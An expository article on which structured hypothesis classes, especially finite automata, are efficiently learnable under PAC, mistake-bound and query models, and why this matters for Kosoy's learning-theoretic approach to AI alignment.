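# Which structured hypothesis classes are efficiently learnable, and why alignment theory cares

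## Hypothesis classes, automata and the alignment question

Computational learning theory studies what a program can learn from data, how much data it needs and how long the computation takes. Its theorems hold relative to a hypothesis class, the set of candidate rules or worlds that the learner assumes contains the true one. A larger class is more likely to contain the truth but is usually harder to learn. Among the most thoroughly studied classes are those built from automata, machines with finitely many internal states that read their input one symbol at a time. Fast algorithms can learn some of these classes from modest amounts of data, but for others, researchers have shown that no fast algorithm can exist unless certain cryptographic problems are easy.

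These results bear on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because some alignment researchers want proofs. One of them is the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, whose programme for a mathematical theory of agents is called the learning-theoretic agenda. In a funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy writes that her group aims to formally prove that alignment protocols work "under clear, well-defined assumptions". In her overview of the programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she argues that experiments alone are not enough because, without a theory, it is very hard to know how a result extrapolates to new domains, scales and architectures. She does not expect proofs to give certainty, since their assumptions may not hold, just as a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is a birthday. For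 a learning agent, the hypothesis class is one of the largest of those assumptions.

### What a guarantee looks like

Suppose an agent acts step by step in an environment it does not know, and collects a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. Regret is the reward the agent loses, over a period, compared with the best policy for the true environment. With H for the hypothesis class, a typical guarantee has this form:

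> For every environment μ in H and every number of steps T, the agent's expected regret in μ over T steps is at most B(T), where B(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows.

If B(T) were 100√T, for example, the bound would be uninformative at 10,000 steps, because it would equal the total available reward. The average loss per step would be at most 0.1 after a million steps and at most 0.01 after a hundred million. The rate matters as much as the limit because an agent meant to learn what people value has to do so in a practical amount of time, and only a bound with a rate can show whether it will.

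The same agent has to do well in every μ in H, because an agent built for one known environment can have zero regret there without learning anything. Kosoy calls this kind of result a frequentist guarantee and contrasts it with Bayes-optimality, which means doing best on average over a weighted collection of possible worlds. We live in only one world, and an agent that does well on average can still do badly in that one.

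The theorem applies to the agent only if the real environment is in H. Learning theorists call this assumption realizability, and it is a strong one for agents in the real world. The theorem is also useless in practice if nobody can run the agent. A learner that checks every member of H in turn may need little data but take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

### Four wishes for a prior

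Kosoy turns these requirements into a specification. It concerns a prior, an assignment of weights to hypotheses before any data come in; the hypotheses with positive weight make up the class. She calls the object she is looking for a frugal universal prior, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists four properties it should have:

1. Hypotheses that are simpler to describe get more weight, which is a formal version of Occam's razor.
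2. The class is rich enough to contain sophisticated models that apply to the real world.
3. For each single hypothesis, a computer can feasibly find a near-optimal policy. "Feasibly" might mean in time polynomial in the length of the history and the description length of the hypothesis.
4. Learning is feasible too: leaving aside traps (irreversible mistakes), some algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of the history and has a good regret bound.

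Kosoy thinks feasible learning is probably a strictly stronger requirement than feasible planning. Both are harder to achieve with a richer hypothesis class. Of the two best-known starting points, one is too rich to be feasible and the other is feasible but not rich enough.

### Every computable world

AIXI is an ideal agent with a very rich hypothesis class, which contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those with randomness. Marcus Hutter proposed it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Each environment starts with a weight of roughly 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. After each observation, the agent multiplies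 each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights. To choose an action, it looks ahead using the weighted mixture of environments, assuming it will take the best option at each future move and averaging over the world's possible responses.

AIXI meets the criteria of simplicity and richness about as well as anything could. Its prediction half, Solomonoff induction, even has the right kind of guarantee. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that Solomonoff induction makes at most E + O(√E) errors on data from any computable source, where E is the number of errors a predictor that knows the source would make.

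The situation is worse for the whole agent. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, define AIXI's optimality as an average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, and in some it can fall far short. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts the case of a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent starts out nearly sure that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever, and so has no reason to test that belief.

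The main obstacle here is computation. Weighing all programs exactly requires knowing which of those still running will ever produce output, and no algorithm can determine that in general. A function is limit computable if some procedure produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer can approximate it, and they prove that AIXI by default is not. One reason is that, although choosing between two equally good actions is trivial, finding out whether they are exactly equal is not. The other is that the usual definition of long-run value conditions on surviving forever. The agent becomes limit computable if one accepts actions that are merely close to the best and defines value recursively.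 This is progress in theory, but the user still can't know how long an answer will take.

Restricting the class of programs helps less than one would hope. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, constructed a version limited to programs of length l and running time t, and its computing time is of order t·2^l. At l = 100 bits, about thirteen characters of text, the factor 2^l is already around 10^30. The speed prior also restricts the class to make the agent computable, but Genewein and colleagues judge that versions of this kind "remain impractical".

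### Small tables of states

Environments that fit in a table are at the feasible end. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent can observe which state it is in, and each pair of state and action has a reward and a probability for each possible next state. When the number of states is small and no mistake is irreversible, known algorithms learn to act near-optimally in polynomial time.

The computation and data needed for learning both grow with the number of states. In Kosoy's example, a world of n objects with m possible states each has m^n states, so twenty objects with ten states each give 10^20. Erickson (2025), in *Finite-State Machines*, counts about 5 × 10^20 configurations of a Rubik's cube (turning the faces reaches a twelfth of them). At nine bytes each, listing them would take about 4.7 × 10^21 bytes. But the cube's rules fit on a page, and people can reason about it without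 such a list. Kosoy concludes that a realistic learner has to exploit this kind of structure. She adds that the feasible priors also usually contain no version of Occam's razor.

The same tension arises when the learner predicts without acting. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction III*, looks for prediction methods that are efficient, have strong proved limits on their mistakes, and predict rich classes of deterministic sequences almost perfectly in the long run. She finds ample earlier work that achieves any two of these but few examples that achieve all three. Solomonoff induction is not efficient. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, lacks strong proved bounds. Some statistical methods have both efficiency and bounds, but on deterministic data their classes often shrink to sequences that repeat. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy suggests that some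 underlying class may explain the success of neural networks, but she points out that nobody has a mathematical description of it, which a theorem about that class would need.

### The deterministic finite automaton

Many hypothesis classes lie between small tables and the class of all programs, and automata are a good place to start exploring them. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, here the bits 0 and 1. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, including the empty string, which has no symbols. A language is any set of strings.

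A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a start state, and a set of accepting states. It begins in the start state and reads a string from left to right, applying the transition function once per symbol. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. Its language is the set of strings it accepts.

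The running example comes from *CMSC 28000 — Lecture 4*, a set of course notes from the University of Chicago. It is a DFA that accepts exactly the binary numbers divisible by 3, and it needs three states, one for each possible remainder:

| State (remainder so far) | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start, accepting) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

Every entry in the table follows the rule that, on bit b, the machine moves from state q to state (2q + b) mod 3. Appending a bit b to a binary number doubles the number and adds b, so its remainder mod 3 changes by the same rule. Since the state equals the remainder at the start, it equals the remainder after every bit. On 10101, which is 21, the machine passes through states 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0, and accepts. On 111, which is 7, it passes through 1, 0 and 1, and rejects. Leading zeros don't change the result, and the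 empty string counts as zero.

A learner has to recover the machine's transition table, or at least a rule that accepts the same strings, from examples such as the machine accepting 11 and 1001 and rejecting 100. The example also shows what happens when the hypothesis class is too small. With the start state fixed, there are only 64 two-state machines over the bits, and a program can check them all quickly. None accepts exactly the right strings, and each misclassifies infinitely many. A correct theorem about learning two-state targets would therefore not help here.

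### Why automata are the test case

Unlike a simple rule over a fixed window of recent symbols, a DFA has memory. For example, a DFA can check whether a binary number is a multiple of 3. Flipping any one bit of a multiple of 3 changes it by a power of two, which is never divisible by 3, so the DFA rejects the new number. This works even if the flipped bit is the first of a million, whereas a rule that looks at the last thousand symbols would miss the change. But a DFA's memory is bounded. This one stores only a remainder, which has three possible values regardless of the input's length. No DFA can accept exactly the strings with as many 0s as 1s, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit.

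Theorists also understand automata unusually well, including where learning fails. These failures are informative because they can extend to richer classes. If a richer class can express every DFA without making its description much longer, then a fast learner for that class is also a fast learner for DFAs, provided that it may answer with any rule it can evaluate efficiently. So a proof that DFAs have no such learner shows that the richer class has none either, in the same learning setting. Positive results do not extend in this way, so anyone who hopes to build a frugal universal prior out of automata has to prove learnability again for each richer class.

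Automata can also replace programs in measures of simplicity. In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) measures the complexity of a sequence by, for instance, the number of states in the smallest automaton that computes any symbol from its position. She treats such measures as candidate tractable analogues of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

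The last reason is that the environments of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, are automata with actions and chance. Suppose an agent supplies the bits to the three-state machine and receives a reward of 1 whenever the machine lands in state 0. The best policy is to choose 0 in state 0, and from state 2 to choose 0 and then 1. If the machine reads the opposite bit one time in ten, the result is an MDP with three states. The problem becomes harder, and closer to what a real agent faces, if the agent sees only its rewards and must work out the state from the history.

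Plain DFAs still fall far short of Kosoy's four wishes, and researchers have extended them in three ways. Probabilistic automata choose their transitions at random, so a hypothesis can describe a noisy process. Tree automata read branching structures instead of strings, and Kosoy regards them as a natural class of hypotheses about computations. The third extension uses a compact language to specify machines whose full tables, like the cube's, are too large to write out. Kosoy would like the resources needed to learn such a machine to grow with the length of its description instead of the number of states.

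## What "efficiently learnable" means

Kosoy's wish, that learning should cost an amount that grows with the length of a description, leaves open what the learner has to achieve, where its data come from and what counts as cost. Learning theorists have settled these points in several ways, and a class can be easy to learn under one definition and hard under another. Four definitions cover most of the results on automata:

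| Definition | Who picks the data | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification in the limit | A presenter who must show every string eventually | Guesses that settle on the target for good | None |
| PAC learning | Chance, through a fixed but unknown distribution | Very probably, a rule that is rarely wrong on new data from that distribution | Examples and computing time |
| Mistake bound | An adversary, in any order | A limited total number of wrong predictions | Mistakes, and computing time per prediction |
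| Exact learning from queries | The learner, plus a teacher who picks the counterexamples | A rule that agrees with the target on every string | Queries and computing time |

### The four definitions

E. Mark Gold introduced identification in the limit in 1967. In this model, a learner receives information about an unknown language piece by piece and guesses the language after each piece. It succeeds if, after some point, its guess is correct and never changes. Gold compared two sources of data: an informant, which eventually presents every string and labels it as inside or outside the language, and a text, which presents only the strings inside.

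With an informant, a learner can identify any DFA. It can list all DFAs from the smallest upwards and always guess the first one that fits the data so far. Every wrong machine ahead of the target misclassifies some string, and the learner drops the machine when that string appears. With a text, no learner can identify every language that DFAs accept, because these languages include every finite set of strings and the set of all strings. An adversary can show strings from a finite set until the learner guesses that set, then add a new string and repeat the process with the larger set forever. Every string eventually appears, so the correct answer is the set of all strings, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often.

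Even the positive result is weak, because the decisive string may not appear in the informant for a billion steps. As with the limit-computable version of AIXI, nobody can tell when the guesses have settled.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, made feasible computation part of the definition. In PAC learning (for "probably approximately correct"), chance draws strings independently from a fixed distribution D, and each string comes with the target's label. The learner gets two tolerances, ε and δ, and has to output a rule h with this property:

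With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the learner outputs a hypothesis h whose probability of disagreeing with the target on a string drawn from D is at most ε.

An efficient PAC learner does this for every target in the class and every distribution D, in time polynomial in the length of the strings, the size of the target, 1/ε and 1/δ.

Kearns's *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning* uses an example to show why there are two tolerances. A learner sees random animals and has to find the attributes that distinguish lions. If midget lions exist but are rare, the sample may contain none, and the rule may wrongly require a lion to be large. This error affects only a few lions, and ε allows for it. By bad luck, every lion in the sample might also be able to walk on two legs, and a rule that requires this would fail on most lions. The parameter δ limits the chance of drawing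 such a misleading sample.

The mistake-bound model assumes no distribution over examples. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes learning as a series of trials. In each trial, the learner sees an unlabelled example, predicts its label, and then finds out whether it was right. The bound on mistakes must hold even if an adversary chooses the examples and their order. One of Littlestone's algorithms learns rules of the form "at least one of these r attributes is present", where the r attributes are hidden among v, and makes at most 2r log₂ v + 2 mistakes. If five of a thousand attributes matter, it makes at most 101 mistakes over a sequence of any length. The bound does not limit when the mistakes happen, since the adversary can repeat one easy example a million times before showing anything new.

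In exact learning, the learner asks queries and must stop after finitely many with a rule that is exactly right. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) illustrates this with poker, where the target is the set of pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. A membership query presents two particular hands and asks whether the first wins. An equivalence query proposes a whole rule, such as "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value", and the teacher either confirms it or gives a pair of hands that the rule gets wrong. Angluin's algorithm L* learns DFAs efficiently from these two kinds of query.

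### The form of the answer

A proper learner must output a member of the hypothesis class, while an improper learner may output any rule that a computer can evaluate quickly. Some problems that are infeasible for proper learners are easy when improper learning is allowed.

Consider rules made of three alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)". Kearns reports a proof by Leonard Pitt and Valiant that PAC learning these rules properly is NP-hard, so an efficient method would yield efficient randomized algorithms for a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. But every such rule is equivalent to a long list of conditions that must all hold, each taking one item from each alternative, as in "A or C or E". With 20 attributes, there are at most 40³ = 64,000 such conditions. A learner can start with all of them and delete each one that a positive example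 violates. The result is an accurate rule, although usually not one made of three alternatives.

The same freedom can also reduce the number of queries a learner needs. Take the class of rules that each accept exactly one string of 20 bits. If the learner may only propose rules from the class, an unhelpful teacher can reject each wrong proposal by giving the string it accepts as the counterexample. This rules out only one candidate at a time, so the learner may need 2²⁰ − 1 queries, over a million. An improper learner can propose the rule that rejects every string. The only counterexample is the string the target accepts, so one query identifies the target.

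An agent that needs good predictions can usually use an improper learner, so negative results are much stronger when they rule out improper learners too.

### Slightly better than guessing

Lowering the accuracy requirement to slightly better than chance does not make a hard class efficiently learnable. A weak learner only has to beat random guessing on every distribution by a small margin that shrinks no faster than the inverse of a polynomial in the size of the problem. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that any class with an efficient weak learner also has an efficient PAC learner of the ordinary, strong kind.

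The proof is a procedure, now called boosting. Simply running the weak learner many times and taking a vote can fail because all the runs may err on the same strings. Schapire's procedure changes the data between runs:

1. The weak learner produces a rule h₁ from the original distribution.
2. The procedure filters the examples so that h₁ is right on half of them and wrong on the other half. What h₁ captured is now useless, and the weak learner has to find something new, h₂.
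3. The weak learner produces h₃ from only those examples on which h₁ and h₂ disagree.
4. The final rule takes a majority vote of the three.

If each rule has an error of at most a on its own distribution, the vote has an error of at most 3a² − 2a³ on the original one, the same as if the three rules made their mistakes independently. An error of 40% falls to about 35%. Applying the procedure to its own output four more times lowers the error to 28%, 20%, 10% and then under 3%, which takes up to 3⁵ = 243 runs of the weak learner in total.

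So lowering the accuracy target does not make a hard class learnable. If no efficient algorithm can reach 99.9% accuracy on a class for every distribution, then none can reliably do even slightly better than guessing. This argument depends on the filtering, which requires a weak learner that works on any distribution. Schapire cites a result of Kearns and Valiant that when the distribution is always uniform, some functions are weakly learnable but not strongly learnable.

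### Size in states or in symbols

The meaning of "polynomial in the size of the target" depends on how we measure size. DFAs, NFAs and regular expressions (patterns like those used in text-search tools) describe the same class of languages, but a language's description in one form can be exponentially longer than in another.

One example is the set of bit strings whose tenth symbol from the end is 1. A regular expression can describe them as any bits, then a 1, then any nine bits, which takes 32 symbols when written out in full. An NFA needs 11 states, because it can guess which 1 is tenth from the end and then count the remaining bits. A DFA has to keep track of the last ten bits, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. For the thirtieth symbol from the end, the expression grows to 92 symbols and the DFA to about a billion states. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of DFA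 states may therefore be useless to someone who knows only that a short expression exists.

Whether regular languages are efficiently learnable depends on how they are represented. A learner with random examples and membership queries can learn DFAs in time polynomial in the number of states. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (Attias, Reyzin and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under assumptions like those in cryptography, the same learner cannot learn regular expressions in time polynomial in their length, at least if it has to handle every distribution.

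### Enough data, too little time

Learning a DFA takes only a modest amount of data.

A DFA with n states over k symbols has kn entries in its transition table, each with n possible values, and any subset of its states can be accepting. With the start state fixed, there are at most n^(kn) · 2^n machines. For n = 2 and k = 2, this gives the 64 two-state machines of the previous section. For n = 10 and k = 2, it gives 10²⁰ · 2¹⁰, or about 10²³. Renaming a machine's states doesn't change which strings it accepts, so many of these machines represent the same rule, and there are fewer rules than machines.

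Let H be any finite class that contains the target, and suppose the learner picks any member of H that fits all m of its random examples. How large must m be? A rule with an error above ε agrees with the target on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and on all m with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad rules, so the probability that even one of them fits the whole sample is less than |H|·e^(−εm). This is at most δ when

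> m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

For the ten-state machines, ln|H| is about 53. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 20 × (53 + 4.6), or about 1,150 examples. After that many examples, we can be 99% confident that any ten-state machine that fits the data is at least 95% accurate. The logarithm keeps the number small, because squaring the size of the class only doubles ln|H|.

The halving algorithm similarly limits the number of mistakes. It keeps every machine that agrees with the data so far and predicts what most of them predict. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining machines were wrong, and it discards them. Since 10²³ is a little more than 2⁷⁶, the algorithm can make at most 76 mistakes on ten-state targets, whatever the adversary does.

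No computer could run it in this form. The first vote is among 10²³ machines, and a computer that evaluated a billion machines per second would need about three million years to count the votes. Searching the whole list for a machine that fits 1,150 examples could take as long. More data would not solve this problem, though a better algorithm might.

Counting machines somewhat overstates the data requirement. A more precise measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of strings that the class can label in every possible way. Kearns recounts that Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that, for fixed tolerances, the number of examples a PAC learner needs is roughly proportional to the VC dimension. In *The VC-Dimensions of Finite Automata with N States*, Ishigami and Tani calculated that the VC dimension of n-state DFAs is (k − 1 + o(1)) · n log₂ n, where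 the o(1) term vanishes as n grows. For n = 10 and k = 2, the leading term is about 33, compared with 76 for the base-2 logarithm of the number of machines. Littlestone proved that the best possible mistake bound always lies between the VC dimension and that logarithm. The VC dimension of NFAs grows as n², so they need more data per state, but still a feasible amount.

### Which definitions imply which

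A mistake bound and a bound on equivalence queries are almost the same thing. At any moment, a deterministic learner's predictions for all possible strings define a rule. Littlestone turns the learner into a query learner by proposing that rule to the teacher and treating each counterexample as a mistake. The query learner needs at most one more query than the original learner's mistake bound. Conversely, a predictor can use a query learner's latest proposal until it makes a mistake, then give the query learner that mistake as a counterexample. Both conversions allow improper proposals, which are rules outside the class being learned.

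Angluin showed how to replace the teacher with random tests, which turns either kind of learner into a PAC learner. Before accepting its i-th proposal, the learner checks it on (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2) new random examples. If the proposal gets one wrong, that example serves as the counterexample. If it gets them all right, the learner stops. A proposal with an error above ε passes its test with probability at most δ/2^i, and these probabilities sum to at most δ. For the halving algorithm on ten-state machines, the tests would use fewer than 50,000 examples, which is many more than the 1,150 that suffice directly but still polynomial.

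It is harder to settle whether every efficiently PAC-learnable class can also be learned efficiently with equivalence queries. The class of rules that each accept a single string is easy to PAC learn, but learning it with equivalence queries can take exponentially long if the learner may propose only rules from the class. That difficulty disappears if the learner may also propose the rule that rejects everything, so this class doesn't settle the question.

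The gap is milder for thresholds. Suppose the target accepts the numbers below some unknown cutoff between 1 and about a million. About a hundred random examples are enough to place the cutoff accurately enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, while an adversary can force 20 mistakes by repeatedly presenting the middle of the remaining range. With unlimited computing time, the gap never becomes exponential for rules about strings of a fixed length, because the halving algorithm has a polynomial mistake bound for any class that can be learned from a polynomial number of random examples.

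The two definitions are not equivalent when computing time is limited. In *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, Blum constructed a class that has an efficient PAC learner but no efficient learner with a polynomial mistake bound. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

The construction starts from a secret random string of b bits at the root of a binary tree with 2^b leaves. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that no fast test can tell from random, turns the string at each node into two strings, one for each child. Each leaf corresponds to one example, whose label is the last bit of the leaf's string. The example contains the leaf's position and, for each node where the path from the root to the leaf turns left, the string at that node's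 right child. From these strings anyone can compute every leaf further to the right, along with its example and label. Computing the leaf's own label, or anything to its left, would require breaking the generator.

A PAC learner draws a sample and keeps the leftmost positive example. It can then label everything to the right of that example correctly, and it rejects everything to the left. Its only errors are on positive examples further left, which are probably rare because none appeared in the sample. About (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples suffice, which is 93 for the tolerances used above. In the mistake-bound model, an adversary can present the leaves from right to left. Any fast learner can then only guess each new label, and will be wrong about half the time. The halving algorithm would make at most b mistakes, since there are only 2^b possible secrets, so the only difficulty is computing time.

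Membership queries do not help with this class, because a useful query would have to contain strings that the learner cannot compute. They do help with DFAs, which have an efficient mistake-bounded learner that uses membership queries but, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient PAC learner from random examples alone. Blum concedes that the tree class is "very non-natural". At the time, every natural class with a known efficient PAC learner also had an efficient mistake-bounded one. A polynomial mistake bound is therefore a stronger property in principle than efficient PAC learnability, though the known classes that have only the latter are artificial.

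### From a learner to an agent

Suppose an agent learns to predict its environment and uses its predictions to choose actions. If its learner only identified the target in the limit, its model would eventually be correct, but possibly after any practical deadline. Exact learning from queries would give it a perfect model in feasible time, but an ordinary environment does not answer equivalence queries. Random tests can replace these queries, but they provide only a PAC guarantee.

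A mistake bound suits an agent better because it holds for every sequence of examples, including those the agent's own actions produce. But it does not limit the damage from any single mistake, and the last mistake may come very late. It also counts wrong predictions rather than lost reward, so bounding regret requires a further argument.

A PAC guarantee holds only for the distribution the training data came from. Kearns gives the example of a child who grows up in a jungle and learns to recognize life-threatening situations. The child knows about tigers but not about oncoming trucks, which does no harm until the child moves to the city and has to learn again from new examples. An agent can change the distribution it faces by acting on what it has learned.

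For example, suppose an agent learns the machine for multiples of 3 from random strings of 20 bits, then supplies the bits itself and earns a reward whenever the machine lands in its accepting state. The string of twenty 0s has a probability of about one in a million, so a rule can misclassify it and still easily meet any realistic ε. But the best policy is to choose 0 every time, which produces that string. An agent whose rule wrongly rejects strings of 0s may never try this policy, and then it will never see the data that would correct the rule. If the rule instead wrongly accepts some rare string, the agent may steer towards that string because of the error. Retraining on the new data can change the agent's behaviour, and so the distribution, once more. The PAC theorem assumes that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and both assumptions generally fail when an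 agent learns while it acts.

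## Why finite automata are hard to learn from random examples

A modest number of random examples is enough to learn a DFA, but checking every candidate machine takes far too long. Some cleverer algorithms work well on particular kinds of automata, but there is good evidence that no algorithm is both fast and reliable for all DFAs. Some of that evidence applies only to learners that must answer with a small DFA. The rest comes from cryptography and applies to learners that may answer with any rule.

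### Finding the smallest machine that fits

For any finite sample of labeled strings, there is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) that fits it, as long as no string appears with conflicting labels. The easiest to build is a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct prefix of the examples. It memorizes the labels, and its outputs on other strings are arbitrary. To generalize, a learner should look for a DFA much smaller than the sample, and the natural choice is the smallest one that agrees with every example. In 1978, Gold and Angluin each showed that finding this smallest DFA is NP-hard.

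Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, retell a short proof by Zhang that shows where the difficulty comes from. The proof starts from graph colouring, the problem of giving each vertex of a network one of K colours so that no two connected vertices share a colour. Nobody has a fast algorithm for this, and one would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Zhang turns the network into a labelled sample whose alphabet has one symbol for each vertex and one for each edge. The machine must accept the empty string and reject every string made of a single vertex symbol. For each edge, it must accept one endpoint followed by the edge symbol and reject the other endpoint followed by that symbol.

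After reading a vertex symbol, a machine that fits this sample is in some rejecting state, which we can treat as the vertex's colour. Two connected vertices must lead to different states, because otherwise the machine would give the same output for both after reading the symbol for their edge, and the two resulting strings have different labels in the sample. So a machine with K + 1 states (K rejecting and one accepting) yields a colouring with K colours, and vice versa. A triangle, for example, produces a sample of ten strings, and the smallest machine that fits it has four states because the three vertices need three colours.

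Even finding a DFA that is close to the smallest one consistent with the sample is hard. Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent DFA with at most m^c states, where m is the smallest possible number and c is any constant. This rules out even a guarantee of m^3, which would allow 1,000 states when ten are enough. Chalermsook and colleagues strengthened the result in 2014 by showing that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest number, where n is the size of the sample and ε is any constant above zero. The prefix tree, which just memorizes the sample, is always within a factor of about n, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a much better factor than memorizing does.

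Dumitru and colleagues proved that deciding whether a machine of a given size fits the data is still NP-complete when the data come from one uninterrupted run instead of a sample like Zhang's, even with only two input symbols. In such a run, an agent sees what happens after every step, so its data are the labels of all prefixes of a single string. If the machine for multiples of 3 reads 10101, for example, the agent sees reject four times and then accept. The proof joins the strings of a colouring sample into one long string and puts a block of 0s before each of them. The blocks are so long that a small machine has to return to the same state after each one, which gives the effect of a reset even though the agent can't reset the machine. The same paper proves that even a rough approximation is hard for several runs, but whether it is hard for a single run remains open.

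These results also rule out proper PAC learners. Suppose a fast learner always answered with a DFA no larger than the target. Given any sample of 1,000 strings, we could have it draw random examples from that sample and set ε below 1/1,000. A DFA with an error that small must classify every string in the sample correctly, so the learner would find a small machine that fits the sample whenever one exists. This would give a fast randomized algorithm for an NP-complete problem.

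This argument does not apply to improper learners. An improper learner can store the labels of the triangle's ten strings in a table and look them up. It makes no errors on those strings, and the table has no states from which to read a colouring. The same method works on the other samples that are hard for proper learners, so ruling out improper learners requires a different kind of proof.

### The eavesdropper as a learner

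*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) gives such a proof. Suppose Alice wants to receive secret messages. She creates and publishes a function f that anyone can compute but only she can invert, because she keeps secret some extra information called a trapdoor. To send her a message x, Bob sends f(x). Eve, who is listening, sees f(x) but cannot recover x in feasible time.

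Eve can make her own training examples for decryption. She picks any message x, encrypts it, and records the pair (f(x), x), where f(x) is the input and x is the correct label. She can make as many of these pairs as she likes without intercepting anything. If a fast algorithm could learn the decryption function from such examples, Eve could run it and then read Bob's mail. So if the code is secure, no such algorithm exists.

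The problem is fair because a compact rule must exist, since Alice uses it every day. With a one-time pad, Alice and Bob instead share a long table of random bits, and the only reason Eve cannot learn that code is that it has no short rule.

Goldreich and colleagues showed in 1986 that some small circuits are unlearnable if one-way functions exist. But circuits are far more powerful than automata. Kearns and Valiant wanted to find the simplest functions that are still hard to learn, so they reworked decryption into a form simple enough for a DFA to compute.

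Their main example is RSA, a widely used code. Alice's public key consists of a number N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. Encrypting x means computing y = x^e mod N. Alice uses the primes to calculate a second exponent d, which decrypts y because y^d mod N = x. For example, if N = 33 = 3 × 11, e = 3 and d = 7, the message 2 is encrypted as 8. It decrypts to 2 because 8⁷ = 2,097,152 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33.

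In this form, decryption looks too complicated for a DFA. The standard method computes y², y⁴, y⁸, … by repeated squaring. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a 2,048-bit key requires a chain of about 2,000 multiplications. Kearns and Valiant removed this chain by making the whole list y, y², y⁴, y⁸, … mod N the learner's input in each example. Eve can calculate the list herself from y and N, so including it leaves the code as secure as before.

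For y = 8, the list begins 8, 31, 4, 16, 25. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, decrypting means multiplying the first three entries. The product 8 · 31 is 248, or 17 mod 33, and 17 · 4 is 68, or 2 mod 33, which is the message. Eve doesn't know to leave out 16 and 25, because knowing which entries to multiply is equivalent to knowing the secret exponent d.

A PAC learner predicts yes-or-no labels, so Eve asks for one bit of the message at a time. These are some of the examples she could make for the last bit:

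| Message x that Eve chose | Input to the learner: y, y², y⁴, y⁸, y¹⁶ mod 33 | Label: last bit of x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8, 31, 4, 16, 25 | 0 |
| 4 | 31, 4, 16, 25, 31 | 0 |
| 5 | 26, 16, 25, 31, 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 13, 4, 16, 25, 31 | 1 |

Multiplying a list of numbers is a much shallower computation than repeated squaring, because one can multiply the numbers in pairs, then the products in pairs, and so on. Beame, Cook and Hoover found an even shallower method, a circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length n. Such a circuit is easy to turn into a Boolean formula, an expression in AND, OR and NOT that cannot reuse an intermediate result. Each extra layer at most doubles the formula's size, so a depth of c·log₂ n gives a size of about n^c, which is polynomial. This already shows that Boolean formulas are hard to learn.

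A DFA also reads its input only once, from left to right, and with a feasible number of states it cannot remember the whole list. Writing the list out many times in a row solves this problem. One way to see why is through a theorem of David Barrington, which shows that a procedure that remembers only one of five values and looks up one input bit per step can evaluate any circuit of depth d in at most 4^d steps. The procedure may not use the bits in the order they are listed, but if the string contains one copy of the list for each step, a DFA can wait in each copy for the required bit, update its value and move on to the next copy. Its states have to record only one of five values and a position in the string. With d = c·log₂ n, at most n^(2c) copies are needed, so the number of states is also polynomial in n.

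To carry out the attack, Eve makes examples, repeats each list the required number of times, and runs the DFA learner once for each bit of the message. For a 2,048-bit key, she sets ε to one in 204,800, so that all the bits are right for at least 99% of messages. If Bob's message is among the other 1%, she can disguise it by multiplying y by r^e for a random r. She then decrypts the result to get xr and divides by r. With y = 8 and r = 2, the disguised message is 8 · 8 = 31 mod 33, which decrypts to 4, and dividing by 2 gives the original message, 2.

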